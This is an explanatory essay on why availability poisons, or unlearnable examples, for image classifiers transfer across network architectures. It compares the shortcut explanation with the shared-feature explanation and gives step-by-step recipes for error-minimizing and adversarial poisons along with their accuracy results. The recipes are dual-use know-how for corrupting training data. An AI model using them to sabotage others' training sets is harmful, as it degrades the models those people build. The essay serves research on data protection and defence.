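# Why availability poisons transfer across architectures: simple learnable patterns or surrogate gradients

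## What availability poisons are and how their transfer is measured

An availability poison is a set of small changes to the images in a training set. The changes are too faint for a person to notice and the labels stay the same, but a neural network trained on the altered images does badly on ordinary ones. Most researchers in the area present the technique as a way for people to protect photographs they post online, since a company that scrapes the altered photographs gets little use out of them. For this reason, the poisoned images are also commonly called unlearnable examples, a name Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021).

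*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability poisons from two similar techniques by timing and aim. A test-time adversarial attack alters the image given to a trained network. A backdoor attack alters the training data, but it leaves accuracy on clean images intact and plants a trigger for later use. An availability poison acts during training and lowers the network's overall accuracy.

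The poisoner usually needs a surrogate network to compute the changes to the data. The poison usually still works when someone trains a network with a quite different architecture on that data, which is called transfer. Researchers explain transfer in two ways. One explanation is that the poison adds simple patterns tied to the class label, which any network learns early in training. The other is that the poison exploits features that the surrogate happens to share with the network trained later.

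### Who knows what

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, call the two parties the poisoner and the victim. The poisoner can perturb the victim's training data but knows neither the architecture, nor the starting weights, nor the training routine. Huang and colleagues add that the poisoner gets one chance, before release, and cannot touch the data again. The victim holds the perturbed images but has no clean originals to compare them with. (The literature is inconsistent about who is attacking whom. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, treat the poison as the defence and training on it as the attack, while other papers have it the other way round.)

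The standard experiment makes poisoning easier than this description suggests, because the poisoner can normally perturb every image the victim will train on and can often compute the noise on exactly those images.

A limit on the size of the noise keeps it invisible. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, and the usual limit is a change of 8 per value, written as 8/255. Huang and colleagues used 16/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The harm depends on how the poisoner arranges the noise, since random noise at 8/255 does little. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, a network trained on images with such random noise reached 90.52% accuracy, against 94.56% for one trained on clean images.

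Some poisons are limited instead by the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squares of all its pixel changes). Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, allow a length of about 1.3 for a 32-by-32 colour image. Noise that used the full 8/255 on every value would have a length of about 1.7. The two budgets are therefore similar, but the length limit lets a poisoner concentrate the change on fewer pixels. Differences in budget can decide which poison looks stronger. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested a poison that blurs each class with its own random filter and moves pixels by nearly 22/255 on average. A victim model reached only 24.74% accuracy when the poison was at full strength, but 87.45% when it was clipped to 8/255.

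The noise can be sample-wise or class-wise. Sample-wise noise gives each image $x_i$ its own perturbation, so the victim trains on $x_i + \delta_i$. Class-wise noise gives all images with the label $y_i$ the same perturbation, so the victim trains on $x_i + \delta_{y_i}$. For example, all frog images get one overlay and all truck images get another. Class-wise noise takes less computation to make and tends to do more damage, but it is easier to find. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show that averaging the images of a class reveals a blurred copy of the overlay.

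### The objective

Formally, the poisoner faces one optimization problem wrapped around another:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

In the second line, the victim picks the weights $\theta$ that minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the network $F$ on the perturbed images. In the first line, the poisoner picks the perturbations $\delta$, within the size limit, that maximize the loss those weights give on clean images from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

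Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network, because each update to $\delta$ would require running the victim's whole training and then differentiating back through it. Every poisoning method that involves a network therefore optimizes a substitute for the real objective, and these substitutes differ a great deal.

### Error-minimizing noise, step by step

The recipe of Huang and colleagues replaces the problem above with one in which both levels minimize:

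$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f'(x+\delta;\theta),y)\right]$$

Here $f'$ is the surrogate. The formula no longer includes clean test loss. Huang and colleagues reason that if the noise already brings the loss on an image close to zero, training has almost no error left to correct, so the model learns almost nothing from the image.

For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the procedure runs as follows.

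1. Take a fresh surrogate (a ResNet-18) and train it for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Go through all the images. For each, hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the noise in 20 small steps, every one of which moves each pixel value by a tenth of the limit in whichever direction lowers the loss for the correct label. Clip anything that strays outside the limit.
3. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed images. If it is still above 1%, return to the first step.

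In symbols, one adjustment of the noise is

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f'(x'_t),y)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ does the clipping. The class-wise version accumulates one perturbation per class instead, takes a single step per image, needs only a fifth of the training set, and stops at an error of 10%. Making the sample-wise noise costs roughly 60% of the time of an ordinary training run. The surrogate gets only a few steps between adjustments, so the noise takes shape alongside a network that is still learning. It is never fitted to a finished one.

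### How researchers test transfer

To measure transfer, the poisoner makes the poison once, with one surrogate model. Several victim models with different architectures then train from scratch on the poisoned data, and the experimenter measures their accuracy on clean test images.

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, each of which responds to a local pattern wherever it occurs. It stacks many layers of these filters, so that later layers respond to larger structures. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses an operation called attention to pass information between any two patches, however far apart. The architectures that fill most transfer tables (ResNet, VGG, DenseNet, GoogLeNet and MobileNet) are all convolutional, so much of the reported transfer across architectures is between networks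 of the same kind.

Raw accuracy can mislead when victims start from different levels. A network that scores 95% on clean data has further to fall than one that scores 85%, and with ten equally common classes pure guessing already earns 10%. It is fairer to divide the loss by what the victim had to lose:

$$\text{above-chance accuracy removed} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{poisoned accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

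Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance accuracy is 10%. It scored 94.37% after clean training and 24.56% after training on sample-wise error-minimizing noise, so the poison removed 69.81 of a possible 84.37 points, or about 83% of the above-chance accuracy. Their ViT fell from 84.99% to 25.39% on the same noise, losing 79% of its 74.99 above-chance points. The ViT's raw drop is ten points smaller, but this exaggerates the difference in transfer because the ViT had less accuracy to lose.

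The same calculation, applied to the original 2021 results of Huang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, gives the following for noise made with a ResNet-18.

| Victim | Clean accuracy, sample-wise test | Accuracy after sample-wise noise | Above-chance accuracy removed, sample-wise | Above-chance accuracy removed, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.77% | 19.93% | 88% | 92% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.42% | 18.89% | 89% | 96% |
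| DenseNet-121 | 95.04% | 20.25% | 88% | 94% |
| VGG-11 | 91.27% | 29.00% | 77% | 92% |

The ResNet-50 victim does slightly worse than the ResNet-18, so the ResNet-18 is not especially vulnerable to noise made with its own architecture. Only VGG-11 does somewhat better, and only against sample-wise noise.

A gap of five points between two victims in different papers is weak evidence of a real difference between them, because results can vary that much when only the details of implementation and training change. The same recipe on the same architecture left an accuracy of 19.93% in 2021, 24.56% in the 2023 test, and 24.82% when Liu and colleagues measured it again in 2026, with a clean accuracy of 91.45%. The share of above-chance accuracy removed ranged from 82% to 88%.

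The measure can also exceed 100%. Fowl and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%, below the 10% expected by chance, which gives a value of 104%. Researchers disagree about whether this is a better result than 10%. Liu and colleagues argue that it is not, because a network that systematically mistakes one class for another has learned something about the images. They would count a poison as perfect when the victim's accuracy is at chance. Others treat the lowest accuracy as the best result.

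Transfer here means that a poison works across architectures when the training routine is more or less ordinary. A poison may well transfer to every architecture tested and still fail against a victim who changes the routine, which can often restore accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network trains on images that an attack perturbs afresh at each step, and restored a ResNet-18 to 85.64% accuracy on error-minimizing noise. Liu and colleagues reached 89.15% by converting the images to greyscale.

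### Nearly all the data must carry the poison

In all of these results, the poisoner perturbed the entire training set. When some of it stays clean, most of the effect disappears. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by sample-wise error-minimizing noise, Huang and colleagues still got 86.85% accuracy from a ResNet-18. Yu and colleagues got 85.2% with 90% poisoned. Liu and colleagues, also at 90%, got 70.37% for the same kind of noise and between 71% and 83% for seven other poisons.

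Most of the gap between the last two studies appears even without the poisoned images. Yu and colleagues' network reached 82.6% when trained on the clean tenth alone, while Liu and colleagues' reached 68.78%. Adding the poisoned nine tenths raised each result by only about two points. So the poison still spoils the images that carry it, but it does not stop the victim from learning from the others.

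Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. Write $L_c$ and $L_u$ for the average loss on the clean and the poisoned images, $\alpha$ now for the poisoned fraction, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. To first order, one training step changes the clean loss by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\left[\alpha\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\right]$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the first term vanishes, leaving $-\eta(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2$. The network then learns from the clean images as though the poisoned ones were absent, only more slowly. The algebra is correct, but the accuracy figures are better evidence for this than the theorem, which assumes right angles throughout training. In the paper's measurements, the gradients for several poisons point almost exactly the same way for the first two or three epochs (passes through the data) and approach a right angle only towards the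 tenth. Those measurements also come from networks training on wholly poisoned data, whereas the theorem describes training on a mix of clean and poisoned data.

A poison's effect appears to depend on how much of a class is poisoned, rather than how much of the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues poisoned every image in a single CIFAR-10 class with error-minimizing noise. Accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6%. Huang and colleagues similarly poisoned the face images of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575, and a face-recognition network then identified those 50 correctly only 16% of the time. People who can alter every picture of themselves are therefore much better protected than those who can alter only half.

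### Opposite recipes, same result

Error-minimizing noise lowers the surrogate's loss. Fowl and colleagues instead trained a surrogate on clean images, froze it, and adjusted the noise to raise its loss, as one does to make an ordinary adversarial example. Huang and colleagues had already tried this with 20 adjustment steps per image and found the sample-wise version harmless. With 250 steps, it became one of the strongest known poisons, and noise made with a ResNet-18 reduced the test accuracy of five convolutional victim models to between 6% and 11%.

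A third family of poisons approximately optimizes the two-level objective itself. One of these, NTGA, uses a mathematical description of how extremely wide networks train as its surrogate. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 33.29% in tests by Yu and colleagues and to 30.22% in the 2026 tests. Poisons made without any network also transfer.

The first recipe makes the surrogate's task trivial and the second makes the surrogate fail, but their update rules differ essentially by a minus sign. Both poisons transferred to a DenseNet-121, which neither poisoner had used. Its accuracy on clean images was 20.25% after training on the first poison and 7.16% after training on the second.

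## The case that poisons transfer because they add simple patterns

Poisons made by opposite methods damage networks that weren't used to make them, which suggests that their perturbations have something in common. To find it, Yu and colleagues studied the perturbations without the images. A linear model, one of the simplest classifiers, could usually predict an image's class from its perturbation. They concluded that the poisons work by giving the victim model a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the training labels but not the labels of clean test images. If the shortcut is simple enough, any architecture will learn it, which is enough to explain transfer. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) describes this as the predominant account of why availability poisons work.

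### A linear model can recover the label from the noise

The test covered four published poisons for CIFAR-10: error-minimizing noise, adversarial noise, NTGA, and DeepConfuse, a method related to NTGA that trains a second network to generate the noise. The adversarial noise was either untargeted, which only raises the surrogate's loss, or targeted, which pushes the surrogate towards a chosen wrong label.

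Yu and colleagues gave each perturbation the label of its image, flattened it into a vector of 3,072 numbers and scaled the vector to length 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the class with the highest score. They also fitted a small two-layer network, 30 units wide. The table gives each model's accuracy on the data it was fitted to.

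| Data | Linear model | Two-layer network | Linear model, noise from a Tanh surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% | – |
| DeepConfuse | 100.0% | 100.0% | not tested |
| NTGA | 100.0% | 100.0% | not tested |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial noise, targeted | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial noise, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% | 92.7% |

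Memorization cannot explain the model's accuracy on the data it was fitted to. With 3,072 inputs, a linear boundary can usually split up to about 6,000 randomly labelled points into two classes, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The same model also had the same opportunity to memorize the clean images, and it classified only half of them correctly.

Class-wise noise would pass this test trivially, since it consists of only ten different vectors. The perturbations in the table are sample-wise, but those within a class resemble each other even though the recipes don't require them to.

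The noise might be linear only because it is computed from a surrogate that uses ReLU. Most modern networks use this activation function, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so they are made up of linear pieces. Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with Tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, and made two of the poisons again. The results were almost the same, as the last column of the table shows.

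They take this to mean that linear separability does not depend on the surrogate's structure at all. The control supports a narrower conclusion, because it varied only the activation function. The surrogates in the study ranged from a three-layer network to a ResNet-18, but all were convolutional.

The figures for adversarial noise are also less certain than the others. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the separability of both the noise and the perturbed images for a larger set of poisons. They report that many were linearly separable, but that adversarial noise and the autoregressive poison were close to clean data in separability, even though the autoregressive poison is still effective. Adversarial noise, the most effective of the older poisons, may therefore be the one that fits this account least well.

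### Why invisible noise can be a strong signal

A network can learn to rely on noise that people can't see, rather than on the object in the picture, because it can add up thousands of small changes that all shift its output in the same direction. People miss the noise because they judge the change at each pixel, and each change is small.

Suppose there are two classes. The poisoner draws one random pattern $\delta$ in which each of the 3,072 values is either $+8/255$ or $-8/255$, adds it to every image of one class, and subtracts it from every image of the other. The length of the pattern is

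$$\|\delta\| = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

Suppose also that the pixel values of ordinary images, on a scale from 0 to 1, are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise at any single pixel is then only an eighth of a standard deviation. But a linear classifier can measure how far each image lies along the direction of $\delta$. Clean images have a standard deviation of 0.25 along that direction, as they do along every other. The poison moves each class 1.74 away from the middle, or about seven standard deviations, so almost no image ends up on the wrong side. With ten classes and ten random patterns, any two patterns lie about 2.46 apart, or almost ten standard deviations.

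The ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the signal is stronger in larger images. It also depends on images in the same class sharing a pattern, which is why random noise drawn separately for each image does little harm.

Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar colours, so they are not independent. The images' total variance is still $3072 \times 0.25^2 = 192$, but most of it lies along a few smooth directions, such as overall brightness, and very little along fine-grained ones. For a pattern drawn at random, seven standard deviations is still a fair estimate, because the average variance across all directions is unchanged.

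Correlation makes the arrangement of the noise much more important. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 also gives a perturbation of length 1.74. But if the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.1, this shift is only a third of a standard deviation, so it would be a poor signal. Noise confined to directions in which photographs hardly vary can far exceed seven standard deviations.

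The example also assumes that the pattern always falls on the same pixels. Most victims crop and flip their training images at random, and a pixel-by-pixel random pattern that moves by even one pixel no longer lines up with the original. Yu and colleagues had to draw their linearly separable synthetic noise in larger patches before it did much harm to victims who used crops and flips. The pattern therefore has to stay simple after the victim's training routine has moved it around, not just be simple for a linear model on fixed pixels.

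### Why training would stop at the pattern

A strong signal explains why a network would use the pattern, but not why it would fail to also learn the object in 100 passes through the data. The usual explanation is based on the loss function.

With two classes, the logistic loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how confidently the network gives the correct answer. The example's contribution to each update carries the weight

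$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This weight is close to 1 for an example the network gets badly wrong, 0.5 at a margin of 0, and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. It multiplies the example's whole contribution, including anything the network would have learned from it about the shape of a frog. The weight shrinks in the same way whether the network's confidence comes from the frog or from the noise.

A toy calculation shows how soon this could happen. Take a linear model that starts at zero and let it see only the pattern from the example above. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, its margin after $n$ steps satisfies, to a close approximation,

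$$m + e^{m} - 1 = \eta\,n\,\|\delta\|^2$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the rate Yu and colleagues used for their ResNets, the margin reaches 2 after 28 steps and 5 after about 500. At 128 images per step, 500 steps is little more than one pass through CIFAR-10. Getting from 5 to 10 would take another 72,000 steps, more than the whole training run of 100 passes. Over that run, each example contributes about as much in total as it would in 31 steps at full weight.

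Among other differences from this setup, a real network has layers, usually trains with momentum (which would speed up learning), and receives the image together with the noise, so it can learn something about the object during the early steps. The calculation only shows that the proposed mechanism is fast enough.

### What the theory of learning order proves

The argument so far depends on the general claim that gradient descent learns simple features first and may then neglect the others. Researchers have tested this claim in a broad range of experiments unrelated to poisoning, but their theorems cover much simpler models than the victim models in transfer tables.

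In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested how much of a network's early performance a linear classifier could explain. They trained convolutional networks on binary tasks, such as telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, and measured how much information the network's predictions gave about the label beyond what the linear classifier's predictions gave. When the network had caught up with the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance on the CIFAR-10 task, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The network then learned more complex functions while retaining the linear part.

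These results are experimental. The paper's one theorem shows that a linear classifier with more input features than examples retains a good simple solution even when training continues until it has fitted all the noise. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open why the linear phase comes first.

On clean CIFAR-10, a linear model fits only about half the training images, so much error remains after the linear phase to drive the network towards more complex functions. On poisoned data, the linear phase could end with nearly every training image classified correctly, leaving little error to drive further learning. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that existing poisons make deep networks behave more like linear models, although nobody designed the poisons to do this.

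The strongest experimental support for neglect comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one experiment, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph of a car to a handwritten 0 and each photograph of a truck to a handwritten 1. Four convolutional architectures (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) all reached 100% accuracy by using the digit. Shuffling the photographs between the classes did not change their predictions, although a GoogLeNet trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly.

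Networks can still rely on a simple feature when complex ones would give higher accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on synthetic data with one simple feature that could give 95% accuracy and many complex features that could each give 100%. The networks used the simple feature and stayed at about 95%.

Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with a hinge loss, which stops penalizing an example once its margin is large enough. Two of the inputs each determine the label perfectly, one with a single cut and the other with two, and the rest are random noise. After a fixed number of steps, the weight on the simpler input is larger than the weight on the other by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the other weight has barely moved from its starting value.

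Shah and colleagues also found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the same synthetic data were all vulnerable to essentially the same small perturbation, because they all relied on the same simple feature. They conclude that what counts as simple is consistent across models. If this also holds for photographs, a poison made with one architecture would work on another even if the two shared only a preference for simple features.

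The main difference from poisoning is that a handwritten digit is large, visible and separate from the photograph. This may also explain why Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training did not cure the preference for simple features, whereas it restores most of a victim's accuracy on error-minimizing noise. An attack limited to 8/255 can erase a pattern with the same limit, but not a digit.

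*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the fading of updates described above. Once a frequent feature has made the network confident, rarer features get too little gradient to be learned properly. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens when a classifier trains with cross-entropy loss on two classes and two features, provided that one feature is stronger and the features overlap slightly across examples. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is accurate for extremely wide networks.

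They illustrate it with points on a plane and a two-layer network of 500 units. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When they shifted the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this. A poison similarly makes a dataset's classes separable by a straight boundary when they were not before.

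*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that the word "simple" covers. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. The paper proves that a wide two-layer linear network has no bias towards the more available feature, while a ReLU network does, and always favours that feature when both are equally predictive. The proof assumes very little scatter within each class and replaces the exact formula for the ReLU network with a quadratic approximation. In experiments, the bias grew with depth, and a ResNet-18 preferred whichever of two coloured shapes covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably.

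Their results are mixed for poisons. A feature is more available when it is larger, but a poison is faint compared with the image that carries it. A feature is also more available when the label is easier to read from it, without a chain of nonlinear steps, and here the poison has a clear advantage over the shape of a frog. The theorem covers only size, so the part of the theory that favours poisons rests on experiments.

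Zhu and colleagues argue that a linear shortcut cannot be the full explanation, because poisons harm linear models less than deep ones. They found that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 still score over 30% on clean images, while deep networks can fall to around 10%. But a linear model has less accuracy to lose, and on Hermann and colleagues' account it also lacks the bias that makes deeper networks drop other features. So the pattern can be linear even if the preference for it comes from depth. Zhu and colleagues' own explanation is that poisons reduce the statistical dependence between a network's internal features for clean and for poisoned images, and that deeper networks amplify this reduction. This describes the damage well but does not rule out a shortcut as the cause.

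The most recent theory qualifies the claim that linear networks have no bias. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks on data that form clusters, where most examples carry a shortcut. They split the training error into independent directions, each of which shrinks as

$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where $t$ is the training time and $\lambda_i$ grows with the spread of the data along direction $i$. Shortcuts shared by most of the examples have large $\lambda_i$, so the network learns them quickly. They also keep a larger influence on the finished network, provided there is real scatter within the clusters, which is what Hermann and colleagues assumed away.

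For the random pattern above, with independent pixels, this gives a $\lambda_i$ of about $3.02 + 0.06$ along the pattern and 0.06 in every other direction, so the network would learn the pattern roughly fifty times faster than anything else. The advantage is less clear with realistic images. If average brightness varies by 0.1, the spread along the brightness direction is about 31, ten times that of the pattern, and a linear network would fit brightness first. But brightness is only weakly related to the class, so most of the error would remain until the network learned the pattern.

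Lim and colleagues also show that networks can still prefer shortcuts when a penalty keeps them from becoming too confident. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed such a penalty to counter gradient starvation. Fading gradients are therefore probably only part of the reason networks rely on shortcuts.

None of these theorems covers a deep convolutional network trained on photographs with invisible noise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that even the earlier experiments relied on partly artificial datasets, because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their own rigorous definition applies to networks with one hidden layer. The theory makes it plausible that victim models learn the pattern and neglect the image, but experiments on poisoned data are needed to show whether they do.

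### What should follow if the view is right

If poisons transfer because they add simple patterns, a poisoner should not need a deep surrogate. Any method that ties a sufficiently simple pattern to each label should work and transfer as well as noise computed with a ResNet. Yu and colleagues recognized that separable noise might be only a side effect of successful poisons, so they tested a synthetic separable poison made without a network. If transfer depended on features learned by a surrogate, this poison would not transfer.

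Removing the pattern should restore learning, since the images are still intact underneath. In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, networks that had ignored the complex features learned them to 100% accuracy once the simple one was removed. An informative experiment on a poison would remove only the simple part of the noise, because removing all of it would restore accuracy under any explanation.

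If poisons transfer because they add simple patterns, a victim model should learn those patterns first. Its accuracy on the noise alone should be high within the first few epochs, and its accuracy on clean images should stay low afterwards. A model that first learned to recognize the objects and later lost that ability would be hard to reconcile with this explanation.

Finally, the victim's architecture should hardly matter, as long as the network is deep and the pattern is as simple for it as for the surrogate. Results for convolutional networks trained on data with error-minimizing noise mostly fit this prediction, with VGG-11 as a mild exception. A linear pattern should affect a vision transformer similarly, because the transformer first applies a linear map to the pixels of each patch. If transformers trained in the same way as convolutional networks repeatedly lost much less of their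 above-chance accuracy, it would mean that either simplicity depends on the architecture or the poison relies on something that convolutional networks share.

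## The case that poisons transfer because models share features

The rival explanation is that transfer depends on what the surrogate has learned. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn many of the same features, whatever their architecture. A surrogate's gradients would then point towards features that other trained networks also use, so noise computed on one network would work on another. The best evidence comes from adversarial poisons, which use a surrogate that can already classify the images to push them towards a wrong class.

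### Fragile features that predict the class

The idea comes from research on test-time attacks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that do predict the class, on new images as well as in training. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

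$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ \ge\ \rho\ >\ 0$$

A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but an attack can flip it. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so networks use both robust and non-robust features. An attack that flips the non-robust ones also fools a second network if that network has learned similar features.

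To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then changed the label to that class. The resulting dataset looks entirely mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still did well on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have carried information about the real classes. They also adjusted unrelated images until a trained network's internal features matched those of the original training images. Networks with other architectures could also learn from these adjusted images, as they should if models share features.

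*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that different networks would share such features because many of these features may respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset.

Other researchers dispute how widely this idea applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights and use no feature of the data. Noise made up of these bugs should fool the surrogate but have little effect on other networks.

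### How an adversarial poison teaches the wrong lesson

Fowl and colleagues perturb images much as Ilyas and colleagues did, but keep the original labels. Their class-targeted version for CIFAR-10 works as follows.

1. Train a surrogate on clean images for 40 epochs and freeze its weights $\theta^*$.
2. Assign each class $y$ a wrong target $g(y)$, three places further down the list of classes. Cats get the target "frog", and frogs get "truck".
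3. For each image, adjust the noise in 250 steps to lower the surrogate's loss for the target class, staying within 8/255.
4. Release the perturbed images with their original labels.

The third step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\right)$$

A perturbed photograph of a cat carries fragile features of a frog, under the label "cat". A victim model that trains on many such photographs learns that these features mean "cat". Clean photographs of frogs contain the same features, so the model classifies them as "cat". It confuses the other classes in the same way.

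This explains how accuracy can fall below chance. A victim that relied only on the fragile features would get every test image wrong.

The victim networks in Fowl and colleagues' experiments behaved largely as this account predicts. They reached at least 99.94% training accuracy on the poisoned images but classified only 6% to 11% of the clean originals correctly. Their mistakes on clean test images also followed the surrogate's pattern of targets, although the victim was a different network.

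The most direct test was to relabel the poisoned images. When Fowl and colleagues gave each image the class that the surrogate predicted for it, a ResNet-18 trained on them reached 78.98% accuracy on clean test images, up from 6.25% with the original labels. If the attack succeeded on every image, none of the new labels matched the object shown, so the objects could only have misled the network and the useful information must have come from the noise.

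Part of the recovery, however, comes from the surrogate's predictions, which carry information about how it divides up images even when the images are irrelevant. As a control, Fowl and colleagues labelled photographs of house numbers with the CIFAR-10 classes that the surrogate predicted for them. Networks trained on these photographs reached 30% to 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their above-chance accuracy was 29% to 45% of what the corrected poisons gave, which leaves more than half to be explained by the features in the noise.

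They also removed every photograph of a cat from the corrected dataset. The network still learned to recognize clean cats from airplane images that the surrogate's noise had pushed towards "cat". But it often classified clean frogs as trucks. The removed cat photographs had been the only images with noise pushing them towards "frog", and the photographs of frogs were labeled "truck". So the network had also learned from the visible frogs, at least when no noise pointed to another label.

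### The choice of surrogate matters more than its likeness to the victim

Fowl and colleagues made the untargeted poison with five surrogates and tested each version on five victims. The table shows the victims' accuracy on clean test images, in bold where the surrogate and victim share an architecture.

| Surrogate | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
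| ResNet-18 | 10.98% | **6.25%** | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86% | 9.71% | 11.44% | 10.64% | 6.82% |
| VGG19 | **20.88%** | 18.53% | 21.48% | 23.77% | 17.59% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66% | 12.42% | 14.84% | 15.95% | **9.60%** |
| Plain convolutional network | 15.43% | 10.05% | 11.88% | 10.30% | 7.95% |

Even the weakest combination, noise from a VGG19 surrogate applied to a DenseNet-121 victim, removed 84% of the victim's above-chance accuracy. Using a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim did not help the poisoner much. Noise from a ResNet-18 left a VGG19 victim with about half the accuracy that VGG19's own noise did, and MobileNetV2 kept more accuracy under its own noise than under noise from three of the four other surrogates.

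Noise still works slightly better when the surrogate and victim have the same architecture. Some surrogates make stronger noise in general, and some victims are harder to poison. After subtracting both averages, VGG19 noise hurts a VGG19 about four points more than expected, and MobileNetV2 noise hurts a MobileNetV2 about two points more, but ResNet-18 shows no advantage. Three matching pairs are only weak evidence of an effect.

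Huang and colleagues used only a ResNet-18 as surrogate, so their original table for error-minimizing noise can't settle the question. It does show that VGG-11 partly resisted the noise on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as well as on CIFAR-10. After training on SVHN with sample-wise noise, VGG-11 kept 35.91% accuracy, while the other three victims fell to between 8% and 10%. But on 100 classes of ImageNet, it did no better than the others.

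The gap between architectures is clearer when the noise is very faint. *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) limited noise from a ResNet-18 to 2/255. On CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was about 75%, the accuracy of four victim networks fell to between 19% and 27%, but a VGG16 kept 66.73%. At 8/255, the VGG16's accuracy fell to 3.15%. Differences between convolutional architectures may therefore matter mainly when the noise limit is tight.

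### More steps and better surrogates

If the noise works by carrying features, the poisoner has to keep adding features of the target class after the noise fools the surrogate, up to the perturbation limit. This could explain why Huang and colleagues' 20 steps failed where Fowl and colleagues' 250 succeeded. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy was 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. Accuracy also fell with more steps for the other four victims, so the extra steps did not merely fit the noise more closely to the surrogate.

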